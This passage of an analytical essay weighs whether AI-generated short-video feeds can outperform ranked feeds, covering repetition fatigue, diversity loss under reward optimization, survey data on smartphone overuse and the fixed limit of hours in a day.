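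Similarity between successive clips is a main cause of fatigue with short video. AI companions also lose some of their appeal. Ratings of warm chatbots fell over a month of daily conversations.

A generator could easily respond by varying its output, but optimization tends to reduce variety. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes how image models trained repeatedly on the same reward drift towards repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that models trained on human preferences settle into a few recurring styles and colours. The video model that Su and colleagues trained on a fixed score also produced increasingly similar clips.

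Suppose a viewer watches 200 clips a day. One formula has an appeal of 5 when the viewer first sees it each day and loses 0.1 with every repetition. All the other clips have an appeal of 4 and are varied enough not to lose any. The platform does best by showing the formula ten times, which adds 5.5 in total and raises average appeal by less than 0.03. If the platform improved the formula until it started at 6, the average gain would still be only about 0.1. But twenty different formulas that each started at 5 would raise the average by 0.55.

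A feed gains more from a wide range of good clips than from a single extraordinary one. Developers can reward variety during training, but they give up some predicted appeal. A ranking system faces less of this trade-off because millions of creators with different lives and tastes already provide variety.

Based on the cuckoo model, people might learn to skip clips with a certain look. They can also decide to resist by deleting the app, as Altman did with TikTok, or leaving the phone in another room. More appealing clips don't stop someone from doing this when they aren't watching any.

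Many people would like to use their smartphones less. Heer (2026), in *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time*, cites a Pew survey from May and June in which just over half of American adults said they spent too much time on their smartphone, and only 3% said too little. Among smartphone owners aged 18 to 29, 70% said too much. Heer cautions that people may give this answer because they feel they ought to disapprove of their own habits.

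Heer also quotes Ruby Thelot, a professor at New York University, who points out that average daily time on Instagram keeps growing and takes this as a sign that people like it. The survey and the usage figures are consistent, because people can want to scroll more than they enjoy it. But the rise in use suggests that good intentions have not been much of an obstacle so far.

### Which limits technology could remove

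Errors in the score are the easiest of these problems to reduce. Gao and colleagues found that *β* fell steadily as reward models got larger, and retraining on fresh reactions helps too. Better reward models should also narrow the advantage ranking gets from past reactions to each video.

Scarce feedback is harder to overcome. Better models can learn more from each reaction, and they may come to predict people's responses well enough to need fewer tests. Cheaper generation alone doesn't help, because it adds clips without adding viewers and could leave each clip with less feedback.

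A more capable generator can probably relieve much of the boredom that comes from repetition, because it can make more kinds of good clips. It can do less to keep a person who has decided to spend fewer evenings on the phone. The app can send that person notifications or make itself harder to leave, but apps with ranked feeds can do that too.

The number of hours in a day is the one limit that technology can't change at all. It applies equally to ranked and generated feeds, and ranked feeds already take up much of that time. When better recommendations get people to spend another hour on TikTok or Instagram, a generative feed can take over that hour but can't add it to their total time on feeds.
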